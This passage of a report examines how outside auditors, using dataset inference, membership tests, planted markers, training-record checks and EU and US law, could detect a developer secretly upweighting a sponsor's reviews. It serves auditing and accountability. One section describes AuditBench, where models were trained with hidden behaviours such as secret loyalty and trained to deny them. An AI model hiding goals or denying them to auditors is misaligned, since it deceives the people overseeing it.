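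To test the set, they trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on it. For a model that sorts news stories into four topics, a set chosen this way from Wikipedia passages gave 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the true training data. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, such a set reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the true data.

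However, the selected text was barely more similar to the true data than random text was. On the Llama model, one measure of distance from the true data was 1.329 for the selected text and 1.331 for random text. The method had found text that has roughly the same effect on a model in training. It did better when Morris and colleagues mixed some of the true data into the public collection, and they suggest that someone could then locate that data.

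If Tarrow's recommendations had leaked onto the web, this method might find them. It might also select Tarrow reviews that the developer never used. For example, if the developer had promoted Tarrow with carefully chosen answers about kettles, the resulting change in the weights might still match Tarrow reviews better than anything else in the public collection. The selected set also does not show how often the developer repeated a document, because the method tends to avoid near-duplicates. Avoiding them helps build a good training set, since choosing the best-matching documents individually gave very similar texts and only 48% accuracy on the news task.

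### Proving that a text was in the training data

An auditor might try to show only that the model trained on a particular Tarrow review. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave this problem its standard form, which is to decide whether a given record was in the training set of a model that answers queries. Most methods measure the loss, because a model that predicts a review's words unusually well may have trained on them.

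Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests for whether a text was in a model's training data often flag texts that merely resemble training examples. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test to a judge, and the accused company discrediting it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar texts. A test for paid reviews could be challenged in the same way, because reviews of the same product, such as a shoe, are very similar.

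Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, make a more general objection. Evidence of this kind is convincing only if the test has a low false-positive rate, the chance of accusing a developer whose model did not train on the text. For a text x, a test statistic T and a region S of suspicious results, the rate is

FPR = P( T(f, x) ∈ S ), where f is trained without x

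The probability is taken over the randomness of training. Measuring it directly would require training many models on the developer's corpus without x, which an outsider cannot do.

Researchers have tried to get around this by testing texts that the model cannot have seen, such as reviews posted after its training data was collected. But newer reviews discuss newer shoes, and the model may predict them badly for that reason alone. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff makes the groups more alike, but if the developer collected its shoe reviews a year before the cutoff, none of the texts was in the training data.

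Another proposal compares how well a model predicts a published text with how well it predicts unpublished drafts of that text. Zhang, Das and colleagues object with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and "Leo Osborne" was equally likely. A developer trains a model on the web without the Harry Potter books. The model will still predict the books' text better with the name "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the books. If running blogs had quoted a Tarrow review, the comparison could mislead in the same way for the review's most memorable sentences.

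Even a perfect membership inference test would not help much against Tarrow's partner. The developer could readily admit that the reviews were in its corpus, along with everyone else's. It is accused of counting them ten times, which membership inference does not measure.

### Markers planted in advance

The false-positive rate is easy to calculate if someone planted a random marker in the text before the developer collected it. Suppose a website about running adds a random six-digit code to a review, invisible to readers but not to web crawlers. An auditor later uses the model to calculate the probability of each of the million possible codes, and the real one is among the 100 most likely.

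If the model never trained on the code, the random choice had no connection with the model. Whatever order the model puts the codes in, only 100 of them can be in its top 100, so the chance that the real one is there is at most 100 in a million, or 0.01%. In general, Zhang, Das and colleagues show that

FPR ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible markers and k is the rank that counts as suspicious. Nobody has to retrain anything. The marker must be meaningless, so that other websites have no reason to repeat it.

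In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made markers that are harder for a developer to spot in the model's output. They picked a random secret prompt and reply, then used optimization to write other texts that teach a model to connect the two. Neither the prompt nor the reply appears in the training data. They then check whether the reply's tokens are among the model's 20 most likely next tokens at each position, which some commercial APIs reveal. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has a 0.04% chance of being among them, and five in a row have a chance of about one in 10¹⁷. The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of getting the result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not weaken detection.

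Few investigations of purchased influence could use such markers, because somebody has to plant them before there is anything to investigate. Markers can't help if Tarrow's reviews are already in the corpus without them. Tarrow could also send its text straight to the developer, and neither would want markers in it. The texts from Bouaziz and colleagues look like gibberish, so a quality filter can remove them.

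A website that planned ahead might also learn how heavily the developer weighted each shoe brand's reviews. It could put a different marker in each brand's reviews, with the same number of copies of each marker. If the model later ranked Tarrow's marker far above the others, the developer had probably trained on Tarrow's reviews more often. Some markers may be easier to learn than others, so the website would need several for each brand. Neither paper tried this.

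### Memorized reviews

Testing whether a model can recite a text requires no preparation. If the chatbot receives the first few words of a long review and writes the next fifty tokens exactly, it is very unlikely to have done so by chance. Zhang, Das and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, and an ordinary paragraph has an enormous number of those. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) identifies texts memorized by commercial models such as GPT-4 by hiding surprising words and testing whether the model can fill them in. An auditor could hide the word "drizzle" in a Tarrow review and see whether the chatbot restores it where most writers would have put "rain".

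Recitation may be the best evidence an outsider can get about how heavily a text was weighted in training, because models memorize text more readily when they see it repeatedly. If the chatbot could fill in the surprising words in hundreds of Tarrow reviews but in almost none of the Brooks reviews from the same website, that would suggest it had seen Tarrow's reviews more often. It would not show that the developer was responsible, since Tarrow may have copied its reviews onto dozens of other sites. A failure to recite the reviews would mean little, because developers try to stop their models from reciting training text.

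### Searching for a preference nobody has named

So far the auditor has known to ask about Tarrow, but alignment auditing, the search for hidden behaviours in a model, often starts without a specific suspicion. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an AI investigator can find hidden behaviours without access to the training data. The researchers used several training methods to produce 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including self-promotion and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained each version not to admit to its behaviour.

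The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one was correct. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar tools reached 52% and 53%. One of them made the target write the user's next message instead of its own, a technique Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity require the weights, but they helped less. An auditor with only an API may therefore lose little in this kind of search, provided the API allows such unusual prompts.

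The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from 40,000 documents describing how the model behaves, and the best tool exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of these models. Others learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. The tools helped much less with these models, and hardly at all after the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Tarrow's reviews describe shoes and don't mention the chatbot, so the chatbot has no text from which to learn that it favours Tarrow. It is therefore probably more like the models trained on conversations.

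On the other hand, the investigator reliably found self-promotion through ordinary chat, because the models promoted themselves in their answers. A brand preference also appears in ordinary answers, but it looks less strange. An investigator who saw Tarrow recommended in 26% of conversations about running shoes would have no reason to suspect that the figure should be 20%. To find the preference, the investigator would first have to ask about running shoes, out of thousands of product categories, and then compare the answers with those of other models.

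## Finding upweighting in the record of a training run

An auditor with the developer's training record could look for purchased upweighting directly instead of inferring it from the chatbot's answers. The record includes the data, sampling weights, data order, code, random seeds and saved checkpoints. If the developer counted Tarrow's reviews ten times, at least one of these should show it. But developers count a lot of text several times for ordinary reasons, so the auditor also has to work out which multiplier was purchased.

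### Ordinary multipliers in Olmo 3

Olmo 3, the family of open models that Parikh and others studied, is close to the best case for an auditor. Ai2 published its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3* how they chose the data. Nothing suggests that anyone paid for a place in Olmo 3's data, so it is a good example of innocent upweighting. Ai2 has since released other fully open models, including Olmo Hybrid in March 2026.

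For pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues collected a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens of cleaned text and drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion from it. For each kind of text, dividing the number of tokens in the mix by the number in the pool gives the average number of times the model was trained on that text.

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
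| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Math web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

A math page counted about eight times as much as an ordinary web page, which is close to the multiplier that Tarrow bought. Developers also differ in how they normally weight sources. GPT-3 trained on more than three passes through Wikipedia, while Olmo 3's pretraining used less than one, so an auditor can't use one developer's weights as the standard for another.

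Ai2 set most of these weights by experiment. It trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures and measured each one's performance on a set of tasks. It then fitted a formula that predicts performance from the mixture and chose the mixture with the best predicted result, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times. An auditor can therefore check a weight against the procedure supposed to have produced it.

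Weights also vary within the ordinary web pages. Ettinger and colleagues sorted these pages into 24 topics, such as "Sports and Fitness" and "Fashion and Beauty", and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. They threw away the bottom 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. If x is a page's quality rank within its topic, from 0 to 1, the number of passes is

w(x) = C (x − 0.4)ᵖ e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x ≥ 0.4, and 0 below that

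For each topic, they chose C, p and λ so that the topic supplied the right number of tokens and the top tier stayed within the limit of seven.

Suppose the topic is shoe reviews and it needs one pass on average, with p = 1 and λ = 0, which makes C about 5.6. A review in the top 5% then counts 3.2 times, a review of middling quality counts 0.56 times, and a review in the bottom 40% doesn't count at all. Two reviews of the same shoe can therefore differ almost sixfold in weight even if nobody has paid for influence.

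The quality score comes from a classifier whose training examples of good text were mainly chatbot conversations and answers to people's questions. A review that explains who should buy a shoe would probably score higher than one that says "great shoe, fast delivery". A brand whose customers write careful reviews could gain extra weight this way. The topic labels are about 76% accurate, so similar shoe reviews can get different topics and different weights.

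Later training stages add further multipliers. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected text, where a single document makes up about 60 times as large a share of the data as in pretraining. Repetition is normal in these stages too. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the largest midtraining mix for the previous generation of models included its Wikipedia text four times. In the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning models, some math questions appear 16 times with different answers.

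Ai2 has adjusted the weight of individual names. While preparing chat data for reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues noticed that a few fictional characters appeared often because people use chatbots for role-play. One character appeared 1,284 times in about 58,000 examples. They capped each character at ten. They also removed SFT answers that mentioned other AI developers, so an audit of AI assistant brands would find Ai2's competitors missing for a legitimate reason.

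### What OLMoTrace can find

Ai2 also built a tool that looks like a shortcut to the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it takes a model's answer and finds passages in the training data that contain the same words. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest version of each match. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
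2. Keep the stretches with the rarest combinations of words. The number kept is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, or about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the search text.

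For the first step, the tool uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it doesn't have to read the whole corpus each time. Looking up a phrase is like looking up a name in a phone book, and the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size. For one OLMo 2 model, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. The search averages 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine without graphics chips.

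No influence function comes close to that speed, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against assuming that the matching documents caused the answer. If the Tarrow chatbot writes "a comfortable shoe for long runs", the tool might return a Brooks review that contains the same phrase, which explains little about why the chatbot named Tarrow. The model could also have learned its preference from thousands of reviews and then expressed it in words that appear in none of them.

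Exact matching can also fail when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but it trailed another method by 30 to 45 points on a ranking score for fragments longer than 15 tokens. Each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share. A chatbot that paraphrases its reviews would cause the same problem.

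For Tarrow, the limit of ten documents per phrase is just as important, because a sentence that the model saw 50 times and one that it saw 50,000 times would both produce ten documents. However, the underlying index can also count how often a phrase occurs in the corpus, and an investigation of upweighting needs that count.

### A brand audit

An auditor with a record like Olmo 3's could investigate Tarrow in four steps:

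1. Count the reviews of Tarrow shoes in the raw web crawl, in the filtered corpus, and in the text as the model actually sampled it.
2. Make the same counts for rival brands and compare the ratios.
3. Trace any excess to particular sources, and look for the rule or decision that put it there.
4. Test whether the excess changed the model's preference.

The table shows how this might look, with invented numbers. Pellan and Dunmere are invented specialist brands of about Tarrow's size.

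| Brand | Reviews in the raw crawl | In the filtered corpus | As sampled in training | Share that survived filtering | Passes per surviving review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrow | 40,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 12.5% | 10.0 |
| Pellan | 50,000 | 6,000 | 6,600 | 12.0% | 1.1 |
| Dunmere | 30,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 13.3% | 0.9 |
| Other shoe brands | 1,880,000 | 235,000 | 235,000 | 12.5% | 1.0 |

The last two columns distinguish between explanations that attribution can't tell apart. If Tarrow's marketing department had flooded the web with reviews, the raw count would be unusually high, but the number of passes would be normal. Copying the same review onto many websites would help Tarrow very little, because developers remove duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues cut their web corpus from 38.7 to 9.7 billion documents this way. Here, Tarrow's raw count is ordinary and its reviews survived filtering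 at the usual rate. The excess appears only at the step where the developer decided how often to use them.

The auditor next has to allow for quality. Suppose the developer's rules give a review in the top tier three passes and any other review an average of 0.75. Of Tarrow's 5,000 reviews, 1,000 are in the top tier. The rules then predict

1,000 × 3 + 4,000 × 0.75 = 6,000 passes

or 1.2 per review. Tarrow's reviews are a little better than average, which explains a little extra weight. It leaves 44,000 passes unexplained.

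Suppose the record shows that all 44,000 reviews came from one source, labelled "consumer guides", which the developer added in midtraining. At 200 tokens per review, they total 8.8 million tokens, or about 0.009% of a stage of 100 billion tokens. That is close to the middle dose in Graf's experiments.

The auditor would then examine the source and ask how it got into the training data. The rivals' counts didn't rise, so the source can't have held reviews of every shoe brand at the same weight. The excess could still be accidental, for example if duplicates were missed.

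The developer's own tests could help settle this. Before Ai2 adds a source to midtraining, it usually trains a model briefly on a mixture of that source and ordinary web text, and compares it with a model trained on web text alone. Ai2 ran 80 such tests on 25 candidate sources of math data. A developer that works this way should have a test showing what "consumer guides" improved. If the developer never tested the source, or added it even though it improved nothing, the auditor has good reason to ask who wanted it included.

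The last step is to retrain the model with the reviews at their ordinary weight. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the total cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per hour per graphics chip. Based on their account of the schedule, repeating midtraining once would cost less than $40,000, but the auditor would also have to repeat the later stages.

Counting should be cheap by comparison. Ai2 spent about $11,300 on computing to filter its initial 252.6 billion web documents, and counting brand names is simpler than filtering. Deciding what to count is harder. "Brooks" is also a surname and a word for small streams, so a plain search would return many pages unrelated to shoes. Ai2's released mix is a reconstruction that includes every token used in training, but a document counts as present even if the model saw only part of it, so counting tokens would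 be safer than counting documents.

The auditor should count praise and criticism separately, because a sponsor could pay the developer to drop bad reviews instead of repeating good ones. If filtering kept 12.5% of Tarrow's favourable reviews but only 2% of its unfavourable ones, while keeping rivals' favourable and unfavourable reviews at the same rate, the number of passes could still look normal.

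It also matters whether the auditor suspected Tarrow beforehand. Reviews of a brand tend to come from a few websites, so one website's quality score can change the brand's ratio. Among thousands of brands, some will have unusual ratios by chance, and an auditor who scans them all and accuses the brand with the most unusual ratio will sometimes accuse an innocent one. A better test would be to plot the ratios for a few hundred comparable brands and see whether Tarrow falls well outside their range.

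Finally, counts of text miss a multiplier applied to the loss, so the auditor has to read the training code as well.

### Purchases with no text to count

This kind of brand audit works only if the purchase took the form of text about the brand. Parikh searched Olmo 3's DPO data and found hardly any mentions of the models' preferred brands, so an audit may have little to count.

The cause may instead lie in a judge model. Ettinger and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge some of their DPO pairs. Ai2 has the most open training record in the field, but while it can publish the pairs and the instructions it gave the judge, it can't publish GPT-4.1's weights or training data.

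Reinforcement learning leaves even less text to search. For open-ended chat, the training data contains only the questions. Olmo 3 wrote its own answers, and another model, Qwen3 32B, gave each one a score between 0 and 1. If Qwen3's scores favoured Tarrow, the published dataset would not show it.

An auditor can test such a judge. Ettinger and colleagues published their judge's instructions, and anyone can download Qwen3 32B. The auditor could take several hundred answers about running shoes, swap Tarrow's name with a rival's, and compare the scores. A consistent difference would show that the judge favours one brand, though such a preference can be innocent. A closed developer's record would need to include the judge, its instructions, the answers the model wrote during training and their scores.

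Models that rewrite training text raise the same problem. For example, Ai2 used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and 5.9 billion tokens of those questions went into midtraining. If a rewriting model softened criticism of Tarrow or left out its rivals, a count of the final text would show an imbalance, but the auditor would need the original discussions to tell whether the rewriting introduced it.

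### Checking a closed developer's record

Anyone can download the record of Olmo 3's training, but a commercial developer would have to hand its record over to an auditor. The developer could supply a false record, so the auditor needs evidence that the training described in the record produced the chatbot's weights.

Repeating the whole run would be very expensive, and rounding differences between chips would prevent an exact match. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method meant to be cheaper, called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor then makes three kinds of check.

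The first check ties the run to one dataset. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone changes a single character. The developer must calculate its random seed from the hashes of all its training documents:

seed = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r )

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, ∘ joins them end to end, and r is a small random number that lets the developer make several runs. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later removed 45,000 copies of Tarrow reviews from its declared dataset, the seed would change, and the new data order would not fit the checkpoints.

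The second check looks for signs that the model trained on the declared text when the record says it did. Choi and colleagues found that a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and that the advantage then fades. They measure this for a document d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on text held out of training − loss on d

If the record places a document between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, M should jump at the tenth. The auditor can test a 1% sample of the data, in which case the seed and memorization checks together take about 1.3% of the computation used for training.

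For the third check, the auditor restarts training from one checkpoint, follows the record up to the next checkpoint, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the developer's. They won't match exactly, but the gap should be small compared with how far the weights moved between the two checkpoints. This takes much more compute per segment, so the auditor can check only a few segments this way.

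Choi and colleagues tested these methods mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. When they secretly added 5% extra text from a different kind of source to one segment of training, the weights moved further than usual and the rerun exposed the difference. Tarrow's purchase is far smaller, about 0.001% of a trillion-token corpus, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't detect small additions.

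The memorization check normally can't find undeclared text, because the auditor doesn't know what text to test. Tarrow is an easier case, since the auditor already has the reviews and only wants to know how often they appeared in training. If the record lists each review once, the auditor could calculate M for the reviews at every checkpoint and look for jumps where the record lists no Tarrow text. Reviews of Pellan shoes would serve as a control, because learning one shoe review probably helps the model a little with others. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would work least well late in training, when Choi and colleagues found the effect weaker and when a sponsor would most want its reviews included.

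Later researchers have concentrated on making commitments during training. In the scheme that *OVIG* (2026) describes, the company training the model saves its state at regular intervals and publishes a combined hash of those states. Only then does the auditor choose which intervals to rerun, so the company can't alter them afterwards. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the trainer commit after every pass through the data. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the auditor reruns k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

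1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 5% of the segments are false, rerunning 60 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1% are false, 60 reruns give about a 6% chance, and the auditor would need roughly 3,000 to reach 95%. A purchase confined to a short stretch of training is therefore hard to find by random checks unless the auditor has some clue about where to look, such as a result from the memorization test. The formula also assumes that a rerun always reveals a false segment, but a few extra reviews in a large batch might change the weights too little to notice. Nguyen and colleagues tested only very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters.

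The most ambitious of these systems, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), has run on real language models. It records every update as it happens. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data batch and of the weights before and after the update, and a digital signature links it to the previous entry. The system also reruns a random selection of updates during training. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the recording and reruns together increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Full cryptographic proofs are much slower. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes nearly a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

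An outsider can use the finished record to check whether a particular text was in the training data. This check doesn't reveal a multiplier. But the record has an entry for each batch, so an auditor should in principle be able to count how many batches contained a given Tarrow review. The practical version relies on the assumption that the trainer can't tamper with the small program that signs the record.

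How much these records would reveal depends on how the developer applied the extra weight. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that signs hashes of the dataset and the finished model. Those hashes would expose a developer that declared 5,000 reviews and trained on a file with 50,000. They would miss the upweighting if the file held each review once and the sampling settings drew it ten times. A record of every batch, like Liu and Sharma's, covers sampling too. But their system can keep the training code private, and code that multiplied the loss on Tarrow's reviews by ten would pass every rerun, because the rerun would use the same code. Someone independent has to read the code to rule that out.

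The record must also cover steps other than training. Ettinger and colleagues made the midtrained version of their 32-billion-parameter model by averaging the weights of two runs with different seeds. If a closed developer did the same, an auditor who checked only one run could miss what the model learned about Tarrow in the other. Choi and colleagues' method also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, because the developer can't calculate a seed from text the model hasn't written yet.

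Confidentiality is a more immediate obstacle. Reruns require chips that can reproduce the developer's training, as well as its data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes rerunning parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, so that the auditor gets the result without taking the secrets away. That could work for a commercial audit too, but the developer would have to agree or be compelled. The developer would also need to have fixed its seed before training began and saved the right checkpoints, months before anyone had heard of a problem with Tarrow.

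## What the law lets an outside auditor demand

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States gives outsiders a general right to inspect how a developer weighted its training data, so a developer can keep that record private unless a more specific law entitles the auditor to it. Regulators and courts can compel a developer to produce much of the evidence, but they need legal grounds to investigate. For Tarrow, those grounds depend mainly on whether the deal counts as disguised advertising.

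### Whether a paid preference is advertising

The main consumer laws in the EU and the US don't mention preferences trained into a model, but they are probably broad enough to cover them.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Its 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements applies this test to promotions that look like independent content. Its Endorsement Guides call for disclosure when a payment would affect how much people trust a recommendation.

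The closest precedent is probably LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. In 2020 the FTC alleged that LendEDU had called its rankings objective while selling the higher places to lenders, and the company paid $350,000 to settle. In Tarrow's case, as in LendEDU's, consumers are misled about whether money affected the advice. A developer could object that Tarrow's money only shifted a probability, whereas LendEDU moved a lender to a definite place in a list, but that seems a weak defence.

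The FTC would have to prove that the developer took payment to favour Tarrow and did not tell users. It would not have to prove that the developer intended to deceive users or that anyone bought the shoes. A public promise of unbiased answers would help the FTC, because American law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for such a claim when making it.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive offers three routes:

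- **Article 7(2)** covers hidden commercial intent, if hiding it is likely to change what the average consumer decides to buy.
- **Annex I, point 11** bans paid promotion in editorial content in the media unless the content makes the payment clear.
- **Annex I, point 11a** bans search results that hide a payment made specifically to achieve a higher ranking.

The two Annex I bans apply whether or not the practice affected anyone's decision. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answer is editorial content, a search result or neither. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology is used. That definition supports treating the answer as a search result when a user asks for the best running shoes.

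The investigator has to prove different things under each provision. Point 11a concerns what the payment was for, so it could arguably apply even if the multiplier had no effect, as might happen with a famous brand. Article 7(2) requires a likely effect on purchases, so the investigator would need evidence that the chatbot's preference had changed. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that payment under point 11 need not be money but must have a definite link to the promotion. Free computing power from a sponsor could therefore count if the investigator could connect it to the extra weight.

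A developer might cite the same court's earlier ruling, in 2013, that a competitor could not use the directive against a newspaper publisher that had run sponsored articles. But the directive covers anyone who acts on behalf of a trader, and a developer that changes its model at Tarrow's request arguably does. The accuser generally has to prove the infringement, but Article 12 lets courts and authorities require a company to substantiate its own factual claims, such as a claim that payments never affect its answers.

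### What developers have to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. The table shows how little of the Tarrow deal a correctly completed template might reveal.

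| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | How Tarrow's deal might appear |
|---|---|---|
| All text | One of three size ranges | The same range with or without the deal |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images and so on | "Yes" and "text" |
| Private data from other third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | "Consumer reviews" |
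| Websites the developer scraped | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | The name of a review site, if it is large enough |
| AI-generated data and AI feedback | The models that produced it | The name of a judge model |

The middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a corpus could grow ten-thousandfold without leaving it. This lack of detail is deliberate. The European Commission states that the template does not require the exact mix of sources, and that it keeps confidential how developers curate data and train their models. The confidential information includes the multiplier that Tarrow bought.

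The last row is more useful, because an investigator who knows which model judged the post-training answers may be able to test that model for a brand preference.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The AI Office checks whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

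California has a similar law, AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* says developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including fine-tuning data. Conventus Law points out that the statute does not define "high-level" and contains no compliance mechanism. According to the law firm ECJ, an earlier draft required a description of each dataset, but the legislature replaced that requirement with the looser wording.

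Developers must disclose, among other things, whether they licensed or purchased their training data, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports. This disclosure covers payments from the developer to the data's owner, so it would not reveal Tarrow's payment to the developer. The developer could truthfully answer that it had bought no shoe reviews.

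Hattingh, a legal commentator, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes how Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, lost its request for a preliminary injunction and appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Even if California wins, the law will not make developers disclose their sampling weights.

### What the European Commission can compel

The Commission can demand more from a developer in private. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request the technical documentation that developers must keep, plus "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply with the AI Act. According to Prighter's *Annex XI*, that documentation covers where the training data came from and how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it.

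The AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code", and appoint independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies in Article 2(2) that access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. That would help in Tarrow's case, because a developer that could read the evaluators' questions would quickly learn which brand they suspected.

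These powers reach the parts of a training record unevenly:

- **Source code** is the clearest case, because Article 92 names it. An evaluator could look for a line that multiplies the loss on Tarrow's reviews, provided that the request covers training code as well as the code that runs the model.
- **Checkpoints** are less certain, because a developer could argue that the regulation covers the model it released and not earlier versions.
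- **Sampling weights** appear in neither article nor in the regulation. The best route is probably Article 91, since they are information about how the developer selected its data. The reference to employee-level access may also cover them, because the engineers who run training can see the settings.

The larger obstacle is that the Commission can use Article 91 only to assess compliance with the AI Act, apart from requests that support its scientific panel, and the Act does not ban paid recommendations as such. Its ban on manipulative techniques requires significant harm, which a slight preference for one running shoe is unlikely to cause. The AI Office would have a better case if the developer's documentation described the source of the reviews but omitted that a sponsor had paid for their extra weight, because it could then treat the documentation as incomplete or misleading.

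National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing consumer law, and their powers are better suited to Tarrow. Article 9 of the EU's regulation on consumer protection cooperation lets them obtain relevant documents and data in any format, inspect premises, and trace flows of money. They may lack the AI Office's expertise with models, so an investigation might need both.

### What American investigators can compel

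The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, for documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. Neither report mentions training data or payments from brands, but the episode shows that the FTC is willing to use compulsory powers on leading developers. It could send the same kind of demand to Tarrow, whose files would probably contain its side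 of any agreement.

In late August 2026, Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the AI Advertising Disclosure Act, a bill that directly addresses paid influence. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10146 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists it as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a chatbot's operator to disclose when a commercial arrangement influenced an answer, including by leaving a brand out.

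The bill specifically covers answers generated using fine-tuning data that a third party provided or funded under such an arrangement. It does not name pretraining data, but its general wording about influence seems to cover Tarrow's reviews. Each operator with more than 50,000 monthly users would also have to keep an internal registry of its commercial arrangements. An investigator could compare the registry with the training record, and a missing entry would itself be a violation.

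Labels would be harder to apply to a trained preference than to an ordinary ad. Of every 26 recommendations Tarrow gets with the deal, about 20 would have happened without it, and nobody can tell which six the deal caused. So the developer would have to label every recommendation of Tarrow, and perhaps answers that omit a rival. A company that built a shopping assistant on the developer's model would have the same duty to its own users, but might not know about the deal.

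The bill also defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange that "influences the content" of an answer. A developer could admit taking the money and argue that the extra weight had not changed any answers. Attribution and retraining would then matter in court because they can test that argument.

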